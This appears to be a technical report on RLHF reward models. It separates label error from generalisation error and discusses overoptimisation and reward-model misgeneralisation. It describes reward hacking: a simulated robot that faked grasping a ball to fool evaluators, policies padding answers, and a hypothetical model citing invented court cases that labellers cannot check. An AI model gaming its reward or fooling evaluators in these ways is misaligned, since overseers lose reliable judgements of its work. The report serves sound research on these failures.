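# Reward-model generalisation error and label error in learning from human feedback

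## How is a reward model trained, and what is it then asked to judge?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge the output to be. Developers train it on human judgements of a limited set of outputs. They then use its scores in place of further human judgements to improve a language model, called the policy, which produces far more text than people could grade. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Below, r̂ stands for the reward model's score.

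A reward model's score can be wrong for two reasons. The people who judged the outputs may have misjudged them, which is label error. Or they may have judged well, but the reward model extends their judgements badly to outputs that nobody has looked at, which is generalisation error. Both errors can give a bad output a high score, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in working out which one is responsible.

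The present form of RLHF dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it. Six years later Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. In 2026 it is one stage among several. In mathematics or programming a checker can often establish whether an answer is right, and developers train directly on the result. Learned preferences remain for what no checker can settle: Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the current focus as human preferences for style and performance. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document one such pipeline at Amazon. It has eight stages, and RLHF comes last, because the team considered a preference score on open-ended tasks the reward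 most exposed to gaming. The stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. (The team commissioned no new human labels for the pipeline, and in one earlier stage an AI judge supplies the score.)

### From comparisons to scores

People are poorly calibrated when they score outputs out of ten, and scoring takes more effort than comparing, so the usual label is a choice between two outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and they released about 65,000 of these comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected theirs in live conversation for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). At each turn, a crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest of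 two replies and continued from there. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The bridge is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

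P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

To build the reward model, engineers usually start from a language model that has already had some supervised training. They remove its last layer, which outputs word probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the parameters to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

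−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the output that the labeller chose, y_l the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the chosen output leads by 1, the pair contributes 0.31; if it trails by 1, the pair contributes 1.31.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and developers have to set the zero themselves (Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0). A difference in score therefore measures how reliably people choose one output over another, not how much better it is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they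 overlook its merits and value it at 0. A wins most comparisons, though B has the higher average value. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's textbook, adds that people's preferences drift while they label and depend on how the question is framed, so the assumption that these preferences reflect a single stable number is made for convenience.

### How often labellers agree

Two people who judged the same pair at random would agree half the time. Casper and colleagues found that agreement rates in the early RLHF studies ranged from 63% to 77%, though these rates were measured between different groups of people. Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, whom the team had not selected for agreement. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers closely, reported 77% between labellers and researchers, and 73% among the researchers. In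 the InstructGPT paper, the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Those studies date from 2020 to 2022. Newer figures depend heavily on the task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on which of two arguments is more persuasive, which is barely above chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead measures how consistent one person is over time. Ten participants compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but it suggests that a fair part of the disagreement between people could come from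 each person's own inconsistency.

Two labellers who agree on 73% of pairs may each be right more often than that. If each picks the better output 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 73% of pairs. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether a disagreement came from carelessness or a difference in taste, and pairs that both labellers get wrong count as agreement.

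### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling. The policy drafts n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were, but the outputs that reach the user now follow a different distribution. Researchers measure how different with the KL divergence: the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n the usual formula is

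KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose all possible outputs are ranked by score, each with a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The position of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and only 10.0 for n = 60,000.

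Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed to be exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. If the policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69) however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when every single output is improbable and n is not too large, which is generally the case for long free-text answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

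Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy π₀:

R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is β times the KL divergence, so it is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The policy that maximises the average score minus this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r̂(x,y)/β). With β = 0.1, one extra point of score therefore multiplies an output's probability relative to any other output by about 22,000, whether or not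 the output deserves the higher score.

It is less clear how much the penalty helps in practice. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty acted like early stopping in their set-up and did not improve outputs at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

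### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

To test how far one can push a policy towards higher scores, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is overoptimisation, in which further optimisation raises the reward model's score while the quality that the developers care about stalls or falls.

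Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what the developers wanted. Lambert says that which kinds of error in the training process cause this is an open research question.

Measuring this rise and fall with human judges is expensive because every point on the curve needs many new comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a large reward model (6 billion parameters) whose scores are treated as the truth in the experiment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models while recording the gold score. The experimenter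 then knows the "true" reward of every output at almost no cost. However, the setup is less realistic, because a gold reward model makes errors of its own and its choices may not vary the way people's do.

### Which outputs the labels cover

Labellers judge a fixed set of outputs from earlier policies. For InstructGPT, most comparisons involved outputs from policies that had received only supervised training, and a minority involved outputs from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI then optimised the policy on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

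Optimisation tends to select outputs that are rare in the labelled set. Suppose labellers have judged 10,000 pairs, so 20,000 outputs, drawn at random from the starting policy. About 20 of these are in the top 0.1% by score, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling returns an output from that top 0.1% in 63% of cases. Reinforcement learning can go further, because after many updates the policy may produce text that the starting policy would almost never produce. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

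Bai and colleagues saw signs of this. When both replies in a pair had high scores, their reward models matched the crowdworker's choice less often. They attributed this partly to a shortage of excellent replies in the data, but good replies are also harder to tell apart, and their scores lie closer together. Their harmlessness data showed the problem more clearly. Crowdworkers had always chosen the more harmful reply, so the data gave little guidance on what a very good answer to a delicate question looks like. At an early stage of the project, many of the optimised policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The harmlessness scores of an optimised policy lay in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where there was little to learn from.

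It can be hard to tell whether a bad score comes from generalisation error or label error. In one of the Anthropic team's test items, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but wrong (it puts the number of electors at 270, when there are 538), and the reward models scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models failed to generalise, since Anthropic researchers had written the wrong reply by hand and the training data contained only model-written text. But they also report that they did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. If those crowdworkers would also have preferred the wrong reply, the reward models predicted their choice correctly and the error was in the labels.

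## What exactly separates label error from generalisation error?

The wrong reply about American elections was hard to classify without knowing which of the two replies the crowdworkers would have chosen. A definition that separates label error from generalisation error therefore needs three scores for every output: the score it deserves, the score the labellers would give it, and the score the reward model gives it.

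### Three scores on one scale

The target reward, r*, is how good an output is by the standard the developers intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as the true, unobserved objective behind the proxy the developers train on.

The label reward, h, is the score implied by the judgements the labelling process would produce for an output, averaged over many repetitions. The process includes the people, their instructions, the time they have and what they see on the screen. If it would pick A over B in 73% of repetitions, then h(A) is 1 higher than h(B), by the same Bradley-Terry curve that reward models use. Every output has a label reward, including outputs that no labeller has seen. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly treats the labellers as a "human" reward model, which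 the trained one imitates but generally cannot match exactly.

The reward model's own score is r̂, as before.

Subtracting these scores makes sense only if they share a zero and a unit. Comparisons do not determine the zero, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that it can even differ from prompt to prompt. A convenient convention is to subtract, for each prompt, the average score of the starting policy's outputs, so that 0 means "as good as the starting policy's average output". (Gao and colleagues recentred their reward models similarly, but with one average across all prompts.) h and r̂ already share a unit, since both measure log-odds of a choice. The target reward r* has no natural unit, so one can scale it until it varies as much as h does across the starting policy's outputs. This scale is also a convention, and a different one would change the size of h −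 r* but not how r* ranks the outputs.

### The split

Many accounts combine every source of error in a reward model's score into a single term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), for instance, writes the true utility as the learned reward plus an error ε. This is enough to explain why optimisation is risky, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to retrain the labellers or collect labels on different outputs.

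To divide the error by cause, one more model is useful. Let r̂_clean be the reward model that the same pairs would have produced without random label error. Then

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r̂_clean) + (r̂_clean − h) + (h − r*)

The formula is new in this report, though each of its divisions has a precedent. It is an identity, so it holds for any values of the four scores.

| Term | What it is | What would remove it |
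|---|---|---|
| r̂ − r̂_clean | Damage done by random label error | Many repeated labels for each pair |
| r̂_clean − h | Pure generalisation error | Labels on the outputs concerned, and a model able to fit them |
| h − r* | Systematic label error | A better labelling process |

It helps to see how r̂_clean would come about. In an ordinary dataset, a pair that the labelling process would decide 73 to 27 gets one label from one person, and 27% of the time that label names the output the process usually rejects. To train r̂_clean, an engineer would replace the single choice with the proportion itself. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on that pair becomes

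−0.73 log σ(Δ) − 0.27 log σ(−Δ)

which is smallest at Δ = 1, exactly the difference in h. If h fits the labellers' choices and the model is flexible enough, r̂_clean therefore agrees with h on every labelled pair, and any remaining difference arises where the model extends those judgements to other outputs. Nobody can afford this for a full dataset, but it is well defined, and repeated labelling approximates it.

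Suppose a reward model gives an output a score of 3.0 when it should give 0.5, an excess of 2.5. If r̂_clean is 2.6 and h is 1.0, then random label error accounts for 0.4 of the excess, pure generalisation error for 1.6 and systematic label error for 0.5. These errors can also have opposite signs. If labellers underrate blunt answers by 1 and the reward model overrates them by 1 relative to the labellers, the errors cancel and the score is correct. A developer who then fixes only the labelling will make the score less accurate.

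The damage from random label error is the hardest of these to classify. Its cause is in the labels, but it appears as a difference between r̂ and h on outputs that nobody labelled, so a developer who compares r̂ with h will count it as generalisation error. The damage also depends on coverage, since a wrong label hardly matters among a hundred similar pairs but may determine how the model scores a whole class of outputs if its pair is the only one of its kind. Under this split, the damage counts as label error because it would vanish if the same pairs had noiseless labels.

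None of the terms measures how much harm an error does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors in a reward into harmful, benign and beneficial, and argues that an error's category depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward. A grossly overrated output does no damage if the policy never comes close to producing it. The terms therefore need averaging over the outputs that matter, and the average over the starting policy's outputs can differ greatly from the average over an optimised policy's.

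"Generalisation error" also has other meanings in the literature. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses it for the gap between a policy's expected performance and its performance on the training set. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) divides the error in the policy's objective into parts due to sampling, to a shift in the reward and to clipping the KL penalty. A policy that the reward model scored equally well on training prompts and new ones would have no generalisation error in the first sense, even if the scores were badly wrong on both.

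### Where the distinctions come from

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, treats label error and generalisation error as separate problems. It proposes that developers could teach an agent what users want if they could provide the right data and if "the reward model generalizes correctly". Its discussion of feedback distribution warns that a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, where machine-learning models seldom give meaningful predictions. Elsewhere, it considers outcomes that users cannot judge unaided, such as machine code or the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem, and proposes that already trained agents help with the evaluation.

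Leike and colleagues also wrote that infinite data from the right distribution, with enough model capacity, would yield the correct reward function. This is true only if the labelling process makes no systematic errors, because infinite data would bring r̂ to h, and such errors make h differ from the correct reward function.

Gao and colleagues distinguish the two errors in the discussion of limitations at the end of their paper. They attribute the overoptimisation in their experiments to a mismatch between the reward model and the ground-truth labels (r̂ − h), and name a mismatch between those labels and what people actually intend (h − r*) as an additional source. Their experiments capture only the first mismatch, because a gold reward model supplied the labels and also served as the truth.

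Casper and colleagues separate the two errors in a taxonomy that sorts the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise (collecting human feedback, training the reward model, optimising the policy), with another group for problems of training the reward model and policy jointly. Under reward-model problems, they write that reward models can misgeneralise "even from correctly-labeled training data", since many different functions fit the same finite set of judgements. The feedback problems include biased or malicious evaluators, carelessness, missing information, and tasks too hard for people to judge. As evidence that some tasks are too hard, they cite a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time.

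The taxonomy's stages only partly match the terms of the split. Biased selection of the examples that labellers see is a feedback problem in the taxonomy but pure generalisation error in the split, because coverage can be poor even if every label is right. Label error from carelessness is not always random, since annotators' mistakes can be correlated, according to the paper. If most tired labellers skim long answers and reward confident openings, asking more tired labellers will not average the mistake away.

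The taxonomy also marks each problem as tractable or fundamental, where fundamental means that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. This distinction does not separate label error from generalisation error, because both include fundamental problems. Simple mistakes by labellers are tractable, but the possibility of misleading labellers is fundamental. Reward misgeneralisation is also fundamental, though the authors call it a marginal case because better sampling should reduce it, but no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of outputs.

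*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest formal precedent. It posits an "oracular" reward R* and assumes that human feedback on the labelled outputs translates exactly into R* and that the reward model fits those outputs perfectly. These assumptions set both kinds of label error to zero, leaving only error on unlabelled prompts and outputs. The paper connects this remaining error to two coverage ratios: the share of all possible prompts that have feedback, and the share of all possible outputs to those prompts that have feedback. Both ratios are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about 10^45 possible outputs of just ten tokens. That count overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish and a reward model can learn from similar text. But with so many possible outputs, even a perfect fit to the labels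 leaves almost every score undetermined by data.

### Two problems that are neither error

Reducing many people's values to one score causes a loss even if every label is sincere and the reward model predicts the labels perfectly. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a brief answer and 30% a thorough one. The brief answer's label reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a policy optimised hard enough will give everyone the brief answer, even though no labeller misjudged anything. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority wins. Chaudhari and colleagues add that an averaged score may match no single person's preferences.

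Developers have to decide whether r* should serve the majority, each user separately or some compromise before they can call any label wrong. Leike and colleagues set such questions aside under the name "preference payload", but the choice affects the diagnosis. If the developers intend to give each user the answer that suits them, r* depends on the user, and no single score can equal it for every user.

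The other neighbouring problem, goal misgeneralisation, lies in the policy. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it received in training was correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the standard example, a video game called CoinRun in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained there can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which an agent does well by r̂ but badly by r*.

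Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward model often shows whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. If the score is low, the reward model is correct and the policy is at fault. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this check on a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They generated preference labels from a known true reward and trained a reward model that correctly predicted 97.6% of held-out choices. The robot trained against it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, because the model had learned to reward a signed difference in position instead of a distance. The reward model gave this robot's policy a score of 277, although it succeeded in only 60% of trials, and gave 124 to a policy trained on the true reward, which succeeded in 99%. Since the worse policy scored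 higher, the fault was in the reward model.

### Three test cases

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the evaluators, and would have fooled them again on a second viewing, so h was high and r* low. This is systematic label error. More clips from the same camera would have produced more of the same wrong labels. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

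Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical reward model trained on data in which the longer answer was always better. The model learns to reward length, and a policy optimised against it writes answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. This is pure generalisation error, because the labels were all correct. If labellers compared one of the new answers with a shorter one, they would pick the shorter, so r̂ is high while h and r* are both low. Gao and colleagues also report that policies in the InstructGPT setting wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

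A developer who sees only bloated answers, however, cannot tell which kind of error caused them. If labellers are impressed by padding, a policy trained on their choices will also write too much, even though the reward model has predicted those choices correctly. Zhao, by contrast, describes labellers who favour detailed answers for a good reason, because the terse ones leave out important qualifications.

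Suppose that during optimisation a policy begins to support its claims with invented court cases that have plausible names and dates. No output in the training data cites invented cases, and every recorded label is correct. The reward model scores the new answers highly, and labellers would too, since they have no time to look the cases up.

Under the definitions above, this is systematic label error, even though the data contain no wrong label and the output is unlike anything in them. The reward model gives the score that labellers would have given, so r̂ − h is close to zero and almost all of the error lies in h − r*. Label error in this sense is a property of the labelling process, so it can exist for outputs that nobody has labelled.

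One could define label error more narrowly, as mistakes in the recorded labels, and this case would then count as generalisation error. The wider definition is more useful in practice, because someone who diagnoses generalisation error will send the new outputs to the labellers, who in this case will approve them and confirm the high score. The labellers instead need a way to check citations. Casper and colleagues observe that reward models learn human approval, which a policy can obtain without doing what is good.

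Real errors may well combine both kinds. Suppose the reward model gives 4 to an answer with invented cases, labellers would give it 1.5 on average, and it deserves −1. Label error and generalisation error then contribute 2.5 each, and the reward model has exaggerated a weakness that the labellers do have. We could only measure the proportions by collecting new judgements of such answers.

### Does r* exist?

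The definitions assume that an output has a real quality, which labels can get wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues concede that this assumption can be challenged, because their oracular reward depends on the reward hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number. Casper and colleagues cite doubts about this hypothesis from several papers. Even if each person has an r*, it may differ from one person to another.

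Part of the split survives this objection, because neither r̂ − r̂_clean nor r̂_clean − h includes r*. One can therefore study how badly a reward model predicts its labellers without any view about what is truly good. Only systematic label error needs a target, and a stated standard that covers the outputs in question is enough. For example, the US has 538 presidential electors whatever one thinks about the reward hypothesis, so a reply that gives the total as 270 is wrong by any standard a developer would plausibly adopt.

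The objection is stronger for matters of taste. If labellers prefer warmer condolence letters than the developers do, h differs from the developers' r*, but it is better to call this a disagreement than an error, and to say whose standard one is using. Where nobody has stated a standard, the third term has no definite value.

### Does h stay still?

Like r*, the label reward is not a fact of nature, and it depends on who gives the labels and under what conditions. Zhao lists task instructions, fatigue and expertise among the things that affect preference labels. Casper and colleagues propose a model in which feedback depends on who is judging, the context, and what that person can see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers labellers who judge an agent's action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. It derives a bound on how much worse the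 trained policy can become if labellers are mistaken about the agent's abilities, even when their labels contain no noise.

So h is defined only for a stated labelling procedure, which includes who labels and what instructions, tools and time they have. Changing the procedure changes h. If the crowdworkers were given a search engine and ten minutes, the label reward of the reply with 270 electors should fall towards its target reward, with no change to the reward model.

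The procedure also determines which mistakes count as random. Suppose one labeller dislikes bullet points. If "asking many times" means asking that person again, the dislike never averages out, so it is systematic. If it means drawing a new labeller from the pool each time, the dislike mostly averages out, so it is random. The second reading is more natural for a dataset with many labellers, but with only three, their individual preferences may affect the reward model with little averaging.

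This dependence creates a trap for anyone who checks a reward model against better labels than it was trained on. Say that crowdworkers supplied the training labels and experts supply the check. The difference between the model and the experts is then

r̂ − h_expert = (r̂ − h_crowd) + (h_crowd − h_expert)

and a large value might mean that the model predicts the crowdworkers badly, or that it predicts them well and the experts disagree with them. To find out which, the developers would have to put the same outputs to the crowdworkers as well, under the original instructions.

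## Can a reward model fail when every label is right?

An experimenter can remove label error by choosing a reward function and using it to label every pair correctly. She then trains a reward model on those labels and optimises a policy against the model. If the policy gets worse as measured by the original function, wrong labels cannot be the cause. Such experiments have produced failures in both language models and simulated robots.

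### What right labels leave open

A reward model may fail even when every label is right, because a finite set of comparisons fits many reward functions equally well. These functions disagree about outputs that nobody compared, and optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the learned function overrates.

Many reward functions necessarily fit the same labels, and some of them disagree on outputs the labels don't cover. If a reward model fits every label, adding 10 to its score for one output that appears in no comparison leaves the fit unchanged. A real network cannot change one score in isolation, because similar texts get similar scores, but the ambiguity also exists between smooth functions. For the feeding robot from the last section, the right reward is −|x|, where x is the position of the spoon, negative in front of the patient's mouth and positive behind it. This reward is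 highest at the mouth, but it equals x whenever x is negative. If the spoon stays in front of the mouth in every labelled trajectory, no number of labels can distinguish the two rewards, and a policy that maximises x will push the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous the reward would remain with unlimited comparisons. If labellers choose with exactly the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, and compare every possible stretch of behaviour, their choices determine the reward of everything that can happen. Labellers who never make a mistake reveal less, because they give the same label whether two outputs differ in reward by 0.01 or by 3. Their choices determine the order of the outputs but not the distances between them. *Models of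 human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments noiseless preferences never contain enough information to identify the best policies. The missing distances don't affect best-of-n sampling, which needs only the order, but they matter for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where they determine how much likelier each output becomes.

In practice, comparisons are limited in number and don't cover everything. Skalse and colleagues note that when the behaviour a policy can reach differs greatly from the behaviour in the training data, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to settle on some of the functions that fit the data rather than others.

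Whether optimisation does harm in practice is an empirical question. The inductive bias might be a good one, or the policy might never reach the outputs where the scores are wrong.

### The gold score rises, then falls

In the founding experiment, Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from a gold reward model. The labels always favoured the output with the higher gold score. The team also tried sampling the labels at random, which gave noisier results. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, trained the proxies on the rest, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty in the main runs.

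The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly the gold score turns back down. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at around 1,400 drafts and lose the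 whole gain at around 200 billion.

These formulas are empirical fits, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Scores for single questions are much more erratic than the averages. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten drafts, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it ranked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top-ranked draft was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

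### Why the fall points to unfamiliar outputs

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the drafts, so a proxy that ranked them as the gold model does could never lower the gold score. The proxies must therefore have ranked some outputs wrongly. But wrong rankings are not enough to explain a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score at a given proxy score is then

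proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score, but it never goes down.

Since the gold score fell, the errors must have been of another kind. The authors expect that the main cause was optimised outputs leaving the training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold score weakens, and they think β mostly measures this effect. This is an inference by elimination, and they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also break the pattern. They did not measure how far the outputs were from the proxies' training data.

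Their formula does imply something testable. If developers split the optimisation into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round, the total gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the fresh labels add βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The team left the experiment to future work.

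The effects of size and data fit the explanation, though they don't prove it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer, whereas α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat guessing. Going over the same data again did not help. A proxy that guesses has a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons brought this to 0.686, training four times on the same 2,000 to 0.684, and training once on 8,000 different ones to 0.655. New examples improve coverage and repetition does not, which is what one would expect if coverage is the problem. But new examples also make a model more accurate on familiar outputs, so this comparison cannot separate the two benefits. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the noiseless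 design to a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.)

A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Robots that learned the wrong feature

The gold-model experiment shows that proxies fail but reveals little about what they learned instead. Tien and colleagues could examine what their reward models had learned, because the models were small networks whose inputs were named quantities such as joint angles and distances. Besides the feeding task, they simulated an arm that must reach a target and a robot that must scratch an itch. They generated trajectories by adding random actions to a skilled policy, and labelled pairs of trajectories using the task's true reward.

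With the largest dataset, the reward models for reaching and scratching predicted 96.6% and 92.8% of held-out choices, much like the one for feeding. The robots trained on these rewards mostly failed anyway:

| Task | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
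| Scratching | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. High angular velocity went with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the reward model had learned this weak correlation. The correlation had little effect within the data, but a robot that spins far faster than anything in the data collects a large reward from it. Removing the irrelevant inputs, including the velocities, drastically improved performance. This did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model's error involved a relevant input, the distance to the mouth.

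More data greatly improved performance on feeding but barely improved it on scratching. Scratching counts as a success only if the tool touches the right place, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received the information needed to judge these conditions but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply once the team added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. So a reward model may learn something simpler than the truth even when its labels are correct and plentiful. In a preliminary trial, the team also collected labels on the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but performance remained poor.

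A reward model can fail when its labels are all correct but leave out some kinds of pair. In one variation, a simulated labeller skipped any pair in which both trajectories were bad. Tien and colleagues list this as a type of noise, but none of the labels given was wrong, so here it counts as a coverage problem. The resulting reward model matched or beat the normal one on held-out choices, but the policy trained on it did far worse.

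### Closer on the training data, further away under optimisation

Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could measure how far each learned reward was from it. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best (0 means equivalent). EPIC averages over a set of situations, so they computed it twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on the behaviour produced during optimisation.

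In one comparison, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the optimised behaviour (0.707 against 0.598). A developer who chose the model that was more accurate on the training data would have chosen the worse one to optimise against.

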